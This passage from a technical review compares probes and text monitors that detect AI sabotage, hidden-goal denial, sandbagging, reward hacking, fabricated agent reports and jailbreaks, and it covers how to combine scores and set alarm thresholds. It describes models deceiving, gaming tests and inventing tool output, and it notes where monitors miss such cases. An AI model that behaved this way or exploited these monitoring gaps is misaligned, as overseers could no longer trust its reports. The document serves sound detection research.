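The best probe on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, caught 73.0% of the steps from the start of the side task onwards, at a false positive rate of 1%. The same model caught 30.2% when given its own actions as text. This probe joins the activations of six layers and pools both their mean and their covariance, a measure of how the entries vary together.

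No probe design was best on every model. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, an average of simple linear probes caught 45.6% and the covariance probe 29.1%. On Kimi K3, the covariance probe caught 64.5% and the linear average 16.4%. Results also depended on the agent's size. The covariance probe caught 14.0% on the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 and 74.7% on the 27-billion version, but did no better on the largest version.

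Two monitors with similar AUROCs can differ widely in how much misbehaviour they catch at a low false positive rate, as the comparison in BashArena shows. On the steps of Qwen3.5-397B that both methods scored, the covariance probe had an AUROC of 0.980 and Claude Haiku 5.5, used as a text monitor, had 0.976. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 73% of the sabotage steps and Haiku caught 35%.

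At the 1% threshold, GPT-6.1 Sol, a text monitor that saw only the agent's actions, caught 65.1% of Kimi K3's sabotage steps in SHADE-Arena, slightly more than the best probe. So Hollinsworth and colleagues aren't quite right that their probes outperformed every such monitor. The commercial monitors are also hard to judge fairly. For example, the provider's safety filter stopped Claude Opus 5.5 from assessing about half of Qwen3.5-397B's sabotage steps.

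The probes had an advantage over the text monitors because the agent's system prompt contained the order to sabotage. The monitors did not see the prompt, but the activations can carry information from it into later steps. Harmless steps from the same runs, taken before the side task began, counted as negatives, which limits how far a probe could rely on the order alone. Every saboteur in these tests was following instructions, and an agent that sabotages on its own initiative may look different to a probe. The researchers set each threshold on the same steps they used to measure performance, so the false positive rate on new traffic could be higher.

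### Lies that the transcript cannot reveal

A reader can check the transcript to see whether an agent did something it denies, but a model's denial that it has a hidden goal is harder to check, because the same words may be true for one model and false for another. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They compared each model's false denials of its own goal with its true denials of goals it didn't have.

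They also tested a method that needs no probe. After the denial they asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible replies:

r = log p(No) − log p(Yes)

A higher r means the model leans more towards admitting the lie. Even if it replies "Yes", it may do so less firmly after a lie than after a true statement. The table compares this self-report with the researchers' most elaborate probe, a small transformer that reads six layers. Recall is measured at a false positive rate of 2%.

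| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Probe recall | Self-report recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a fictional cloud company | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Deflects requests that would harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters users who seem to work at Anthropic | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Favours itself in comparisons | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
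| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Fails maths questions in English on purpose | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |
| Median | 0.91 | 0.91 | 40% | 39% |

Overall, the model's own answer did as well as the probe, and it did much better than the probe for the two models with assumptions about gender. This weakens the case for a probe here, at least while models have not been trained in ways that would make them more convincing when questioned about a lie. The two methods often differed on the same model, so using both might work better.

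The test also leaves out the lies that would be hardest to catch. The researchers kept only false denials where the model's written reasoning revealed the goal, so a text monitor that could read the reasoning would have caught all of them. They removed the reasoning before running the probe, so the results apply to cases where the reasoning is unavailable. The results may not carry over to models whose reasoning never mentions the goal.

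The weakest result was for the model that fails maths questions, with an AUROC of 0.63. In a further experiment, the transcript also contained a maths question and the model's deliberately wrong answer, and the AUROC rose to 0.93. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without such a reminder the model may not quite believe that it has the goal, in which case its denial is not a lie. A simpler explanation could also account for the result, which is that the wrong answer in the transcript is evidence against the denial.

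The model that promotes a cloud company does so only when its system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer. It behaves normally for free-tier users, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials to them. Those denials may well be honest, but an auditor who questioned the model only as a free-tier user would miss the promotion.

Probes detected political falsehoods better than self-report did. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked Chinese models 90 sensitive questions and compared answers that a judge rated clearly deceptive with those it rated fully truthful. For the Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, every probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98, while self-report ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 across all the Qwen sizes. On Kimi K3, however, self-report reached 1.00. The judge's cut-offs excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers, presumably including most of the difficult ones.

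### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the test, for example when a model edits the tests its code is supposed to pass. *HACKTRACE* (2026) tests detectors that run while a model writes code. The AUROC was between 0.962 and 0.981 on tasks with editable tests, depending on how the detector pooled its scores, and at least 0.996 on tasks with read-only tests. The basic version caught between 76.5% and 100% of the hacks at a false positive rate of 1%, depending on the set of test cases, and between 60.0% and 98.7% at a rate of 0.1%.

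These are some of the best recall figures for any behaviour, but much simpler methods came close. A logistic regression on 22 features of the code reached 0.991 on the tasks with editable tests, higher than any online detector. Qwen3-8B, asked to judge the code as text, reached 0.995 on the read-only tasks but only 0.672 on the editable ones. For this kind of hack, most of the evidence seems to be in the code itself. An online detector may still be useful if it can flag the hack before the code is finished.

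*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) also describes its detector as a linear probe, but it works from the text of a run instead of the agent's activations. A separate encoder turns the agent's task, reasoning, commands and their results into 128 numbers, which a logistic regression classifies. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.947 on 690 runs and caught 83% of the hacks at a false positive rate of 5%. A group of language-model judges given the same text had almost the same AUROC, but their recall was 21 percentage points lower. The best single judge had an AUROC of 0.972. These figures are evidence that low-compute classifiers can detect reward hacking from text, but they don't show whether an agent's activations would add anything.

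Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, passed a model's own activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. For each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they fine-tuned one version on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. They then trained a classifier on the autoencoder's output to tell the two versions apart, and tested it on versions fine-tuned on mixtures containing 5% to 90% hacking examples.

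The classifier's F1 score on these mixtures, measured against GPT-4o's judgments of the answers, was between 0.76 and 0.95. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are right) but does not give the false positive rate, so the result is hard to compare with the others. The classifier could also have learned to recognise the effects of the fine-tuning in general, rather than hacking, because every token from the first version counted as hacking during training, even where the text was harmless. Its scores rose with the share of hacking examples, but they would have done so whichever of the two it had learned.

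### High-stakes requests and unsafe answers

A probe for high-stakes requests detects when a mistake would have serious consequences, even if neither the user nor the model is misbehaving. A developer can use it to decide which conversations need closer checks. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe of McKenzie and colleagues caught fewer of these requests than the best language-model monitor, so it is more useful as a low-compute first filter than as a replacement for the monitor. The cybersecurity probes on Gemini have a similar role for attacks by users.

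Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chan, Yong and Bach in which probes applied only to a model's reasoning predicted whether its answer would be safe before it gave one, and did so at least as well as text monitors. They also cite work in which probes were at least as good as text monitors at detecting models that deliberately give false answers to harmful requests.

The best time to monitor the reasoning seems to differ between models. Wilhelm and colleagues found that the score for reward hacking was highest early in Llama's reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen's it rose towards the end. The pattern held when they changed the reasoning length from 64 to 512 tokens. A monitor that stopped after the first part of the reasoning would therefore suit Llama better than Qwen.

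Including an agent's earlier reasoning in the input can make a probe less accurate. When Hollinsworth and colleagues kept this reasoning in the sabotage transcripts of Nemotron-3 Nano, the AUROC of their probes fell to between 0.47 and 0.60, which is close to chance. On the much larger Nemotron-3 Ultra, the AUROC changed by less than 0.02. Small models may fail to retain the relevant information over a long text, although the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

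### False statements made without intent

Hollinsworth and colleagues count a statement as a falsehood only if the model believes it to be false. If a model presents an invented date or citation as fact without believing it to be false, they class this hallucination as honest, and their probes are not meant to detect it.

One of their experiments separates belief from correctness. They asked a model the same multiple-choice question ten times and kept the question only if the model always chose the same answer. That answer counted as its belief, right or wrong. They then added a hint pointing either to that answer or to a different one. If the model switched to the hinted answer, its new answer counted as deceptive. They then asked, "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" and ran the probe.

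On Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the transformer probe and self-report both came close to a perfect AUROC. The probe did better on Qwen3.5-2B and on the two smaller Nemotron models. Self-report measures output confidence, since it uses only the probabilities that the model gives to its possible replies. Every server that generates text already computes these probabilities, so there was little reason to prefer the probe for the larger Qwen models.

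With a threshold set in advance for a 5% false positive rate, the probe caught 53% to 97% of the deceptive answers on the larger models, with an actual false positive rate of 0% to 7%. On the smallest models, it flagged at least 20% of honest answers. The probe is supposed to give a low score to wrong answers that the model represents as true, so it would not help detect hallucinations of this kind.

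The false-claims probe in *AgentDecept* is closer to a hallucination detector, because its labels depend on whether a claim matches the record, not on intent. In one run, GLM 5.3 FlashX reported that it had returned several Amazon purchases and gave the return numbers. The returns had all failed, and the model had made up both the numbers and the tool output. Zhang and colleagues count this as falsification whether or not the model knew its claim was false. The probe's AUROC of 0.979 therefore covers both lies and mistakes, and an auditor would still have to work out which of them had caused an alarm.

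Probes for truth are older, and their early results are a reason for caution. Natarajan and colleagues recount that classifiers trained in 2023 to tell true statements from false ones failed when other researchers tested them on negated versions of the training statements. If the classifiers had learned truth, negating a statement would have reversed their output.

### The evidence by behaviour

| Behaviour | Best evidence | Weakest point |
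|---|---|---|
| Deception in conversations | Apollo Research: AUROC 0.96 to 0.999, recall 95% to 99% at 1% false positives | The harmless cases were unrelated chat; a similar probe averaged 0.689 on the ten datasets of Natarajan and colleagues |
| False reports by agents | Zhang and colleagues: AUROC 0.979, recall 18.9% at 1% and 56.8% at 2% | 37 deceptive runs, and activations from a different model |
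| Sabotage | Hollinsworth and colleagues: recall of the best probe 46% to 73% at 1% on three large agents in SHADE-Arena | The agents had orders to sabotage, which the text monitors did not see |
| Denial of a hidden goal | Hollinsworth and colleagues: median AUROC 0.91, median recall 40% at 2% | The model's own answer did as well |
| Reward hacking | *HACKTRACE*: AUROC 0.962 or higher, recall 76.5% to 100% at 1% | A simple classifier on the code did about as well |
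| High-stakes requests | McKenzie and colleagues: recall 43% at 1% | The best text monitor caught 55% |
| Unsafe answers, from reasoning | Chan, Yong and Bach: at least as good as text monitors | The best point at which to read the reasoning may differ between models |
| False statements without intent | Zhang and colleagues: AUROC 0.979 for false claims of any kind | The labels do not separate mistakes from lies |

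## Combining several probes into one score

A battery returns one score per probe, but raising an alarm is a yes-or-no decision. A developer can give each probe its own threshold or combine the scores into one number. A combined score can catch a conversation in which several probes score moderately high but none would raise an alarm alone. It can also mislead if the scores are on different scales or if two probes respond to the same thing.

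### Putting the scores on one scale

Adding raw scores makes little sense because each probe has its own units. Doubling a linear probe's weights and bias doubles all its scores, but the probe still ranks conversations in the same order and has the same AUROC. The layer, the pooling rule and the penalty on large weights also affect the units. The usual remedy is to standardise each score:

z = (s − μ₀) / σ₀

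where s is the raw score, μ₀ is the probe's mean score on harmless cases and σ₀ is the standard deviation of those scores. Suppose three probes score the same conversation as follows (all numbers invented):

| Probe | Raw score s | Harmless mean μ₀ | Harmless standard deviation σ₀ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | −2 | −4 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Reward hacking | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| High stakes | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |

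The reward-hacking probe has the highest raw score, but harmless conversations often score 3 on it. The deception probe has the lowest raw score, but that score is the most unusual for a harmless conversation.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, standardise scores this way in a monitor for groups of AI agents that may be secretly working together. The harmless cases have to match the conditions in which the probe will run, because the preceding prompt can shift its scores. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, trained probes for four affective states, such as wellbeing and focus, and then asked the model to rate its own state. At the start of the model's answer, the probe scores differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from scores at the same position after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted the scores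 just as much. A monitor that adds a question before reading its probes should therefore add the same question when it measures μ₀ and σ₀.

A high z means a score is unusual among harmless cases, which is not in itself evidence of harm. A probe that has learned nothing useful also produces z-scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The same z can be rarer on one probe than on another. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, about one in 740 exceeds z = 3, but scores from a probe with occasional stray peaks will exceed it more often.

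### Four combination rules

- **Maximum:** S is the largest z. One high score is enough, and the other probes add nothing. The rule assumes that a given z is equally worrying whichever probe produces it.
- **Average:** S is the mean of the z-scores. This suits probes that are equally reliable measures of the same thing. In a battery of ten, one probe at z = 5 and nine at 0 give an average of only 0.5.
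- **At least one:** P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, where each p is the probability that one behaviour is present. The rule needs probabilities that match real frequencies, and it assumes that the behaviours occur independently of each other.
- **Fitted weighted sum:** the log-odds of harm are c + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, and the logistic function turns them into a probability. Logistic regression learns the weights and the intercept c from labelled conversations. The rule assumes that a unit of z on one probe always adds the same amount, whatever the other probes show.

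For the conversation above, the maximum is 2.0 and the average is 1.17. Suppose training gave weights of 1.2 for deception, 0.8 for reward hacking and 0.5 for high stakes, with an intercept of −3. The log-odds are then 2.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 − 3 = 0.3, a probability of about 0.57.

The rules can disagree about which conversation is the most worrying:

| Conversation | Deception z | Reward hacking z | High stakes z | Maximum | Average | Fitted probability |
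|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the example) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.17 | 0.57 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.33 | 0.27 |

The maximum ranks C first. That would be a mistake if C is an honest conversation about a medical emergency, since high stakes are not misbehaviour. The fitted sum ranks C last because the high-stakes probe has a small weight, and it ranks B first because B's three moderate scores add up.

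Suppose that the three probes in conversation A correspond to probabilities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10. The at-least-one rule gives a probability of 1 − 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.40, that at least one of the three labels applies. Leaving out "high stakes", which is not a misbehaviour, lowers this to about 0.34. The rule also assumes that the labels are independent. If the two less likely labels applied only when deception did, the result for all three would be 0.30, and if no two labels ever applied together, it would be 0.45. Small errors in the probabilities add up in a large battery. For an ordinary conversation, probabilities of 0.05 from each of twenty probes combine to give 0.64.

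In one simple case, the best weights for the fitted sum follow directly from how well each probe works. Suppose that each probe's z-scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 for both harmful and harmless cases, and that the harmful cases average δ instead of 0. If the probes are also independent within each class, a score of z changes the log-odds of harm by

δz − δ²/2

so the best weight is δ itself. Under these assumptions, the deception probe with its weight of 1.2 would have an AUROC of about 0.80, and the high-stakes probe with 0.5 about 0.64. The intercept of −3 would mean that about 14% of the training conversations were harmful. If only 0.1% of live conversations are, the developer has to lower the intercept to match, and the probability for conversation A drops from 57% to about 0.8%. The ranking of conversations stays the same.

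Mohsin and Rahman tested whether a sum of this kind beats the maximum. They combined scores from one probe run on each agent in a group of three to eight, rather than from probes for different behaviours. At a false positive rate of 1%, the highest agent score caught 86% of 1,000 collusion attempts. A sum of log-likelihood ratios, which measure how much more an agent's score resembles a colluder's than an honest agent's, caught 85%. A third rule, which compares the suspects' average score with that of the other agents, caught 76%. The sum probably did not help because a single colluder's score was usually high enough already. The probe relied mostly on the instruction to collude, which made the colluders easy to separate. A sum might help more when each score is weak.

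### When probes overlap

A weighted sum counts the same evidence twice when two probes respond to it. Suppose the developer adds an exact copy of the deception probe to the example and gives it the same weight. The log-odds rise from 0.3 to 2.7 and the probability from 0.57 to 0.94, although the copy adds no information about the conversation. The at-least-one score rises from 0.40 to 0.58, while the maximum stays at 2.0.

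Fitting all the weights together avoids this if the training data show the overlap. For k equally good probes with a correlation of ρ between each pair, measured within the harmful and harmless classes, the best weight for each probe is δ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). The distance between the two classes' average combined scores, in standard deviations, is then

d = δ √( k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) )

Six independent probes would separate the classes 2.4 times as well as one. With ρ = 0.85, the average correlation that Natarajan and colleagues found among six of their deception probes, the factor is only 1.07. (Their figure may not hold within each class, which is what the formula requires.)

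Probes for different concepts can overlap much less. Martorell and Bianchi found cosines from −0.45 to 0.54 between the directions of their four affective probes, with a median absolute value of 0.26. A cosine of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles. The correlations between the probes' scores, measured after the rating question, ranged more widely, from −0.85 to 0.79, but their median absolute value was 0.15. These ranges cover eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Most pairs of scores therefore shared little, while a few were close to duplicates or opposites. The concepts were moods rather than kinds of misbehaviour, so a developer would have to measure the overlap in a safety battery separately.

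Probes overlap in a combined score when their scores vary together on real conversations, and comparing their directions is not enough to find this. If a model's activations on three harmless texts are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), a probe that reads the first entry and one that reads the second have directions at right angles, but their scores are identical on all three texts.

Low overlap is also the reason why a weak detector can improve a stronger one. Each detector's score is partly signal and partly noise. When two detectors make different errors, a case that misleads one of them often gets a sensible score from the other, and the noise partly cancels in the sum. Take a strong detector with δ = 2 and a weak one with δ = 1, under the same assumptions as before:

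| Correlation within each class | AUROC of the strong detector | AUROC of the plain average | AUROC with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

If the two detectors' errors are independent, even a plain average of their scores beats the strong detector alone. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the weak detector adds nothing, and the plain average does worse than the strong detector alone. Above 0.5, the best weight for the weak detector is negative, because subtracting its score removes noise that the two share. The negative weight is statistically sound, but an auditor may find it odd that a higher deception score from the weak detector can make a conversation look safer.

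### Choosing weights without labels

A developer may have labels for each probe's own training task but none for the conversations the battery will monitor. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested two ways to weight a set of probes in this situation. Their probes mostly judged whether a statement was true. The researchers started with 128 or 256 directions, either random or the principal components of the activations (the directions along which the activations vary most).

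The first method uses consensus, adding the probes one at a time with a weight of 1 if the new probe agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples and −1 if it does not. The second method measures each probe's AUROC on an easy labelled task, here comparing numbers, and weights the probe in proportion to exp((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1). A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 therefore counts about 55 times as much as one at chance.

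Neither method of combining probes was reliable. The consensus method rewards agreement, but probes can agree because they all respond to something other than the target. When Canavan and colleagues added text to maths problems in which a character endorsed one of the solutions, the accuracy of most methods they tested, including single probes and prompts, fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. On public political claims, nearly every method tracked a claim's political leaning more closely than its accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. The ensembles built from principal components were the exception, so combining probes helped on these claims.

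The test closest to misbehaviour detection used computer commands, some of them malicious. When 99% or 100% of the unlabelled training examples were safe, no ensemble exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A single probe trained on the number comparisons reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model. Serious misbehaviour is rare in ordinary traffic, so the unlabelled conversations a developer collects will usually be similarly imbalanced.

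Canavan and colleagues also tried scaling all the probes to equal variance, which brought no improvement. Their probes were principal components, which are ordered by how much the activations vary along them, so equal scaling gives the minor components as much influence as the main ones. Differences in scale between trained probes are mostly accidental, so this result does not contradict the case for standardising a battery of them.

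### Passing uncertain cases to a text classifier

The second detector can also be a text classifier, meaning a language model that reads the conversation as text. This takes far more compute than a probe, so several systems run a probe on everything and call the text classifier only for selected cases. They differ in which cases they select and how they use the second score.

McKenzie and colleagues rank all conversations by probe score and send the k% closest to the median to a text classifier. With k = 20, these are the conversations between the 40th and 60th percentiles. The final score for these cases is the average of the two detectors' scores:

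s = ½ (s_probe + s_classifier)

The other conversations keep their probe scores. The researchers also tried sending the highest or lowest scores to the classifier, taking the maximum of the two scores, and replacing the probe's score altogether. The median rule with averaging gave the most consistent results.

In these tests, the combination usually reached the same AUROC as the text classifier with a half to a third of the compute. For example, running a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain worked as well as running it on all of them. Adding a weaker monitor, a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, still improved on the probe alone, which is consistent with the arithmetic for detectors that make different errors. The combination did not improve on the best performance of the strongest classifier, Llama-3.3-70B.

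The median rule suits these tests better than it suits live traffic. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median lay close to the boundary between the two classes. If only 1% of conversations are high-stakes, the median conversation is ordinary, and the uncertain cases are nearer the 99th percentile. A developer would then have to centre the selection on the alarm threshold.

Kramár and colleagues do something close to this for Gemini, with two thresholds on the probe score. The system raises no alarm if the score is below the lower threshold, and raises one without further checks if it is above the upper threshold. If the score is in between, a language model decides, and the system ignores the probe's score. A wider gap sends more cases to the language model. The thresholds need not be equally far from the probe's normal alarm threshold, so the system can, for instance,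 require very strong evidence before it raises an alarm without consulting the language model.

The researchers report that their probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash together had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. They also describe a setting that sends 8% of cases to the language model. If every case cost the same, those calls alone would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything, so the two figures probably come from different settings or reflect a mix of short and long prompts.

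The separate error rates suggest why the two work well together:

| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations over several turns flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Weighted error | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The probe caught more known jailbreaks than Flash and flagged fewer harmless security questions, but Flash missed about half as many of the escalating and story-based attacks described earlier. The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all real traffic is harmless.

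Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to the language model raised the error again, presumably because it began to override correct answers from the probe. Flash gave better results than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost, even though the researchers did not count the cost of Pro's reasoning. However, the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. The researchers also chose the best settings using the test data, which they consider acceptable because they varied only one parameter.

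### Averaging the probe and the classifier

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues tested whether combining two detectors improves detection even when it saves no compute. They took a weighted average of the log-odds from a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Both had learned to predict the same label, so their scores were already on similar scales. On the paper's recorded jailbreak attempts, the pair missed fewer attacks than either detector alone. It also outperformed a pair of text classifiers that used more compute.

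This seems to be because the probe's errors were more independent. Its scores had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku classifier's scores than another text classifier's scores had, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. The researchers chose the weights on the test set, which makes the result slightly optimistic, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

Their final system combines averaging with selection. The probe scores every conversation while Claude writes its reply. If the score passes a threshold, the Haiku classifier reads the conversation too, and the final score is

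z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

where each z is a detector's log-odds, not a standardised score. For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the result is −0.7, so a confident classifier can overrule the probe. Unlike the Gemini system, this one never acts on a high probe score alone.

The table compares this system with three earlier ones that use only text classifiers. To measure robustness, people tried to obtain answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

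| System | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities / attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and reply together | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

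The system with the probe uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier. Newer models and a more efficient pipeline account for a factor of about three, and most of the rest comes from running the classifier on only 5.5% of conversations. The final system refused 0.05% of all traffic, so fewer than one in a hundred of the conversations that the probe sent to the classifier ended in a refusal.

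The evidence on robustness is weaker. The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but that rate is based on one success in 198,000 attempts. At the single classifier's rate, that many attempts would produce between one and two successes on average, so the difference could easily be chance. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and payments between some of the tests. No participant found an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system. No participant in the main test of the earlier two-stage system found one either, but experts outside that test later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

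Unlike averaging alone, the two-stage design can miss a harmful conversation because a low probe score keeps it from reaching the classifier. If the probe forwards 90% of attacks, the system's recall cannot exceed 90%, however good the classifier is. The first threshold therefore has to be low enough to forward many harmless conversations too. McKenzie and colleagues found that their high-stakes probe could give a lower score to a dangerous request when it followed a harmless one. One of their prompts asked for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street.

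### What developers say they run

Kramár and colleagues recommend combining a probe with a language model, but their published error rates come from test datasets, not from the probes Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

In a study published by Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues tested their final system on conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, meaning the system scored real conversations but did not act on the results. It would have refused 0.05% of traffic, compared with 0.38% for the version that Anthropic published in 2025. However, the researchers' own rebuild of the 2025 design had a rate of 0.073%, which means that much of the improvement did not come from the probe. They also found that the probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

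*Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth's November 2026 article in TIME, reports that Anthropic's probes flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user, but gives no error rates. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar two-stage system at OpenAI, in which a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns a sensitive topic such as biology, and a second classifier that needs more compute examines the conversations that do. Anthropic's first stage already checks for attempted misuse, so an ordinary biology question need not reach the second.

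The detailed results from Google and Anthropic both cover one probe and one text classifier, aimed at a single area of misuse. They support combining detectors that make different errors, but they don't cover a score that merges probes for deception, reward hacking and other behaviours. A developer building such a score would also have to decide how much each behaviour should count.

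## Setting the alarm threshold and counting false alarms

Suppose a service handles a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, and runs a probe with a recall of 60% at a false positive rate of 1%. The probe catches 60 harmful conversations. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or 9,999 conversations, so only 0.6% of its alarms are correct. At five minutes per alarm, an auditor would need about 840 hours to review them all.

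A high AUROC gives no warning of this because it does not depend on how common harm is. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, does:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of conversations that are harmful, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, the same probe has a precision of 98%. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets in this way, which is fine for comparing detectors but tells an operator little about the workload. For half of the alarms in the example to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.006%.

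A second detector can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a text classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate checks the 10,059 flagged conversations. It keeps 54 of the harmful conversations and about 100 harmless ones, so roughly a third of the remaining alarms are correct. This assumes the classifier does no worse on conversations the probe wrongly flagged than on others.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that false positive rates of 20% to 40% could be acceptable for a first filter whose alarms only trigger further analysis. In the example, a rate of 20% would send about 200,000 conversations to the next stage, which is too many for a team of auditors to read but not for a language model.

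### How false alarms multiply

If the ten probes of a battery each flag 1% of harmless conversations independently of each other, the share that at least one of them flags is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

or about 96,000 false alarms in the million conversations. Setting each probe to 0.1% keeps the total at or below 1% however the alarms overlap, but every probe then loses recall.

The same thing happens when one probe reads a task many times, for instance before each action of an agent. If each reading of a harmless task raises an alarm with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one alarm in n readings is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5%:

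| Readings per task | Harmless tasks with at least one alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

Readings of one task are rarely independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits that hold however the readings are related. If each of n readings has a false-alarm rate of p, the false-alarm rate per task is at least p and at most np, capped at 1. With ten readings at 5%, the rate per task can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. It is 5% if the alarms always occur together, for example because a phrase in the system prompt misleads the probe at every step. It is 50%, which is higher than it would be with independent readings, if no task ever raises more than one alarm.

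Gao points out that more data on single readings cannot narrow this range. The developer has to decide what counts as one case and measure false alarms per case. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) do this for whole outputs, counting a safe output as one false alarm if any step in it crosses the threshold. But an agent may produce several outputs for one task, so if an auditor reviews tasks, it is better to count false alarms per task.

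The developer sets the threshold using only the highest score from each harmless case, so fifty-nine readings from six conversations count as six cases.

### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

A developer can choose a threshold by weighing false alarms against missed detections or by setting a limit on false alarms. Kramár and colleagues took the first approach for the Gemini probes, using validation data to find the thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of false alarms and missed attacks. They used different kinds of data for validation and testing so that the thresholds would not be fitted to the test conditions.

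With a fixed limit, the obvious method is to take 100 harmless cases and put the threshold where five of them exceed it. But another 100 cases would give a different threshold, and the true false positive rate could easily be 7% or 8%. Gao uses a stricter rule from earlier statistical work:

1. Collect m independent harmless cases and sort their maximum scores from highest to lowest.
2. For each rank r, calculate an upper bound on the share of new harmless cases that would score above the r-th highest score. The bound is the 95th percentile of a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, and it holds with 95% confidence whatever the distribution of the scores.
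3. Choose the lowest threshold whose bound is within the limit, and raise an alarm only for scores strictly above it.
4. If even the highest score has a bound above the limit, set no threshold.

A developer needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to certify a 5% limit on false alarms with 95% confidence. Suppose the threshold is the highest of m harmless scores, and more than 5% of all harmless cases would exceed it. Then all m sampled cases fell within the lower 95% of scores, and the chance of that is at most 0.95ᵐ, which is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59. At the same confidence level, a 10% limit takes 29 cases, a 1% limit 299 and a 0.1% limit 2,995.

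With only 59 harmless cases, setting the threshold at the highest score also makes it stricter than a 5% limit on false positives requires. On average, one new harmless case in 60 scores above it, so the false positive rate is about 1.7% and recall is lower than the limit would allow. More harmless cases bring the rate closer to the limit.

Schirmer and colleagues compare a guarantee of this kind with a weaker one, called conformal risk control, which keeps the false alarm rate within the limit on average over all the calibration samples a developer might have drawn. It allows k alarms among n harmless cases as long as (k + 1)/(n + 1) is within the limit, so 19 cases are enough for a 5% limit. But with 19 cases, the true rate would exceed 5% in about 38% of calibration samples. The stricter rule is safer when each false alarm has serious consequences.

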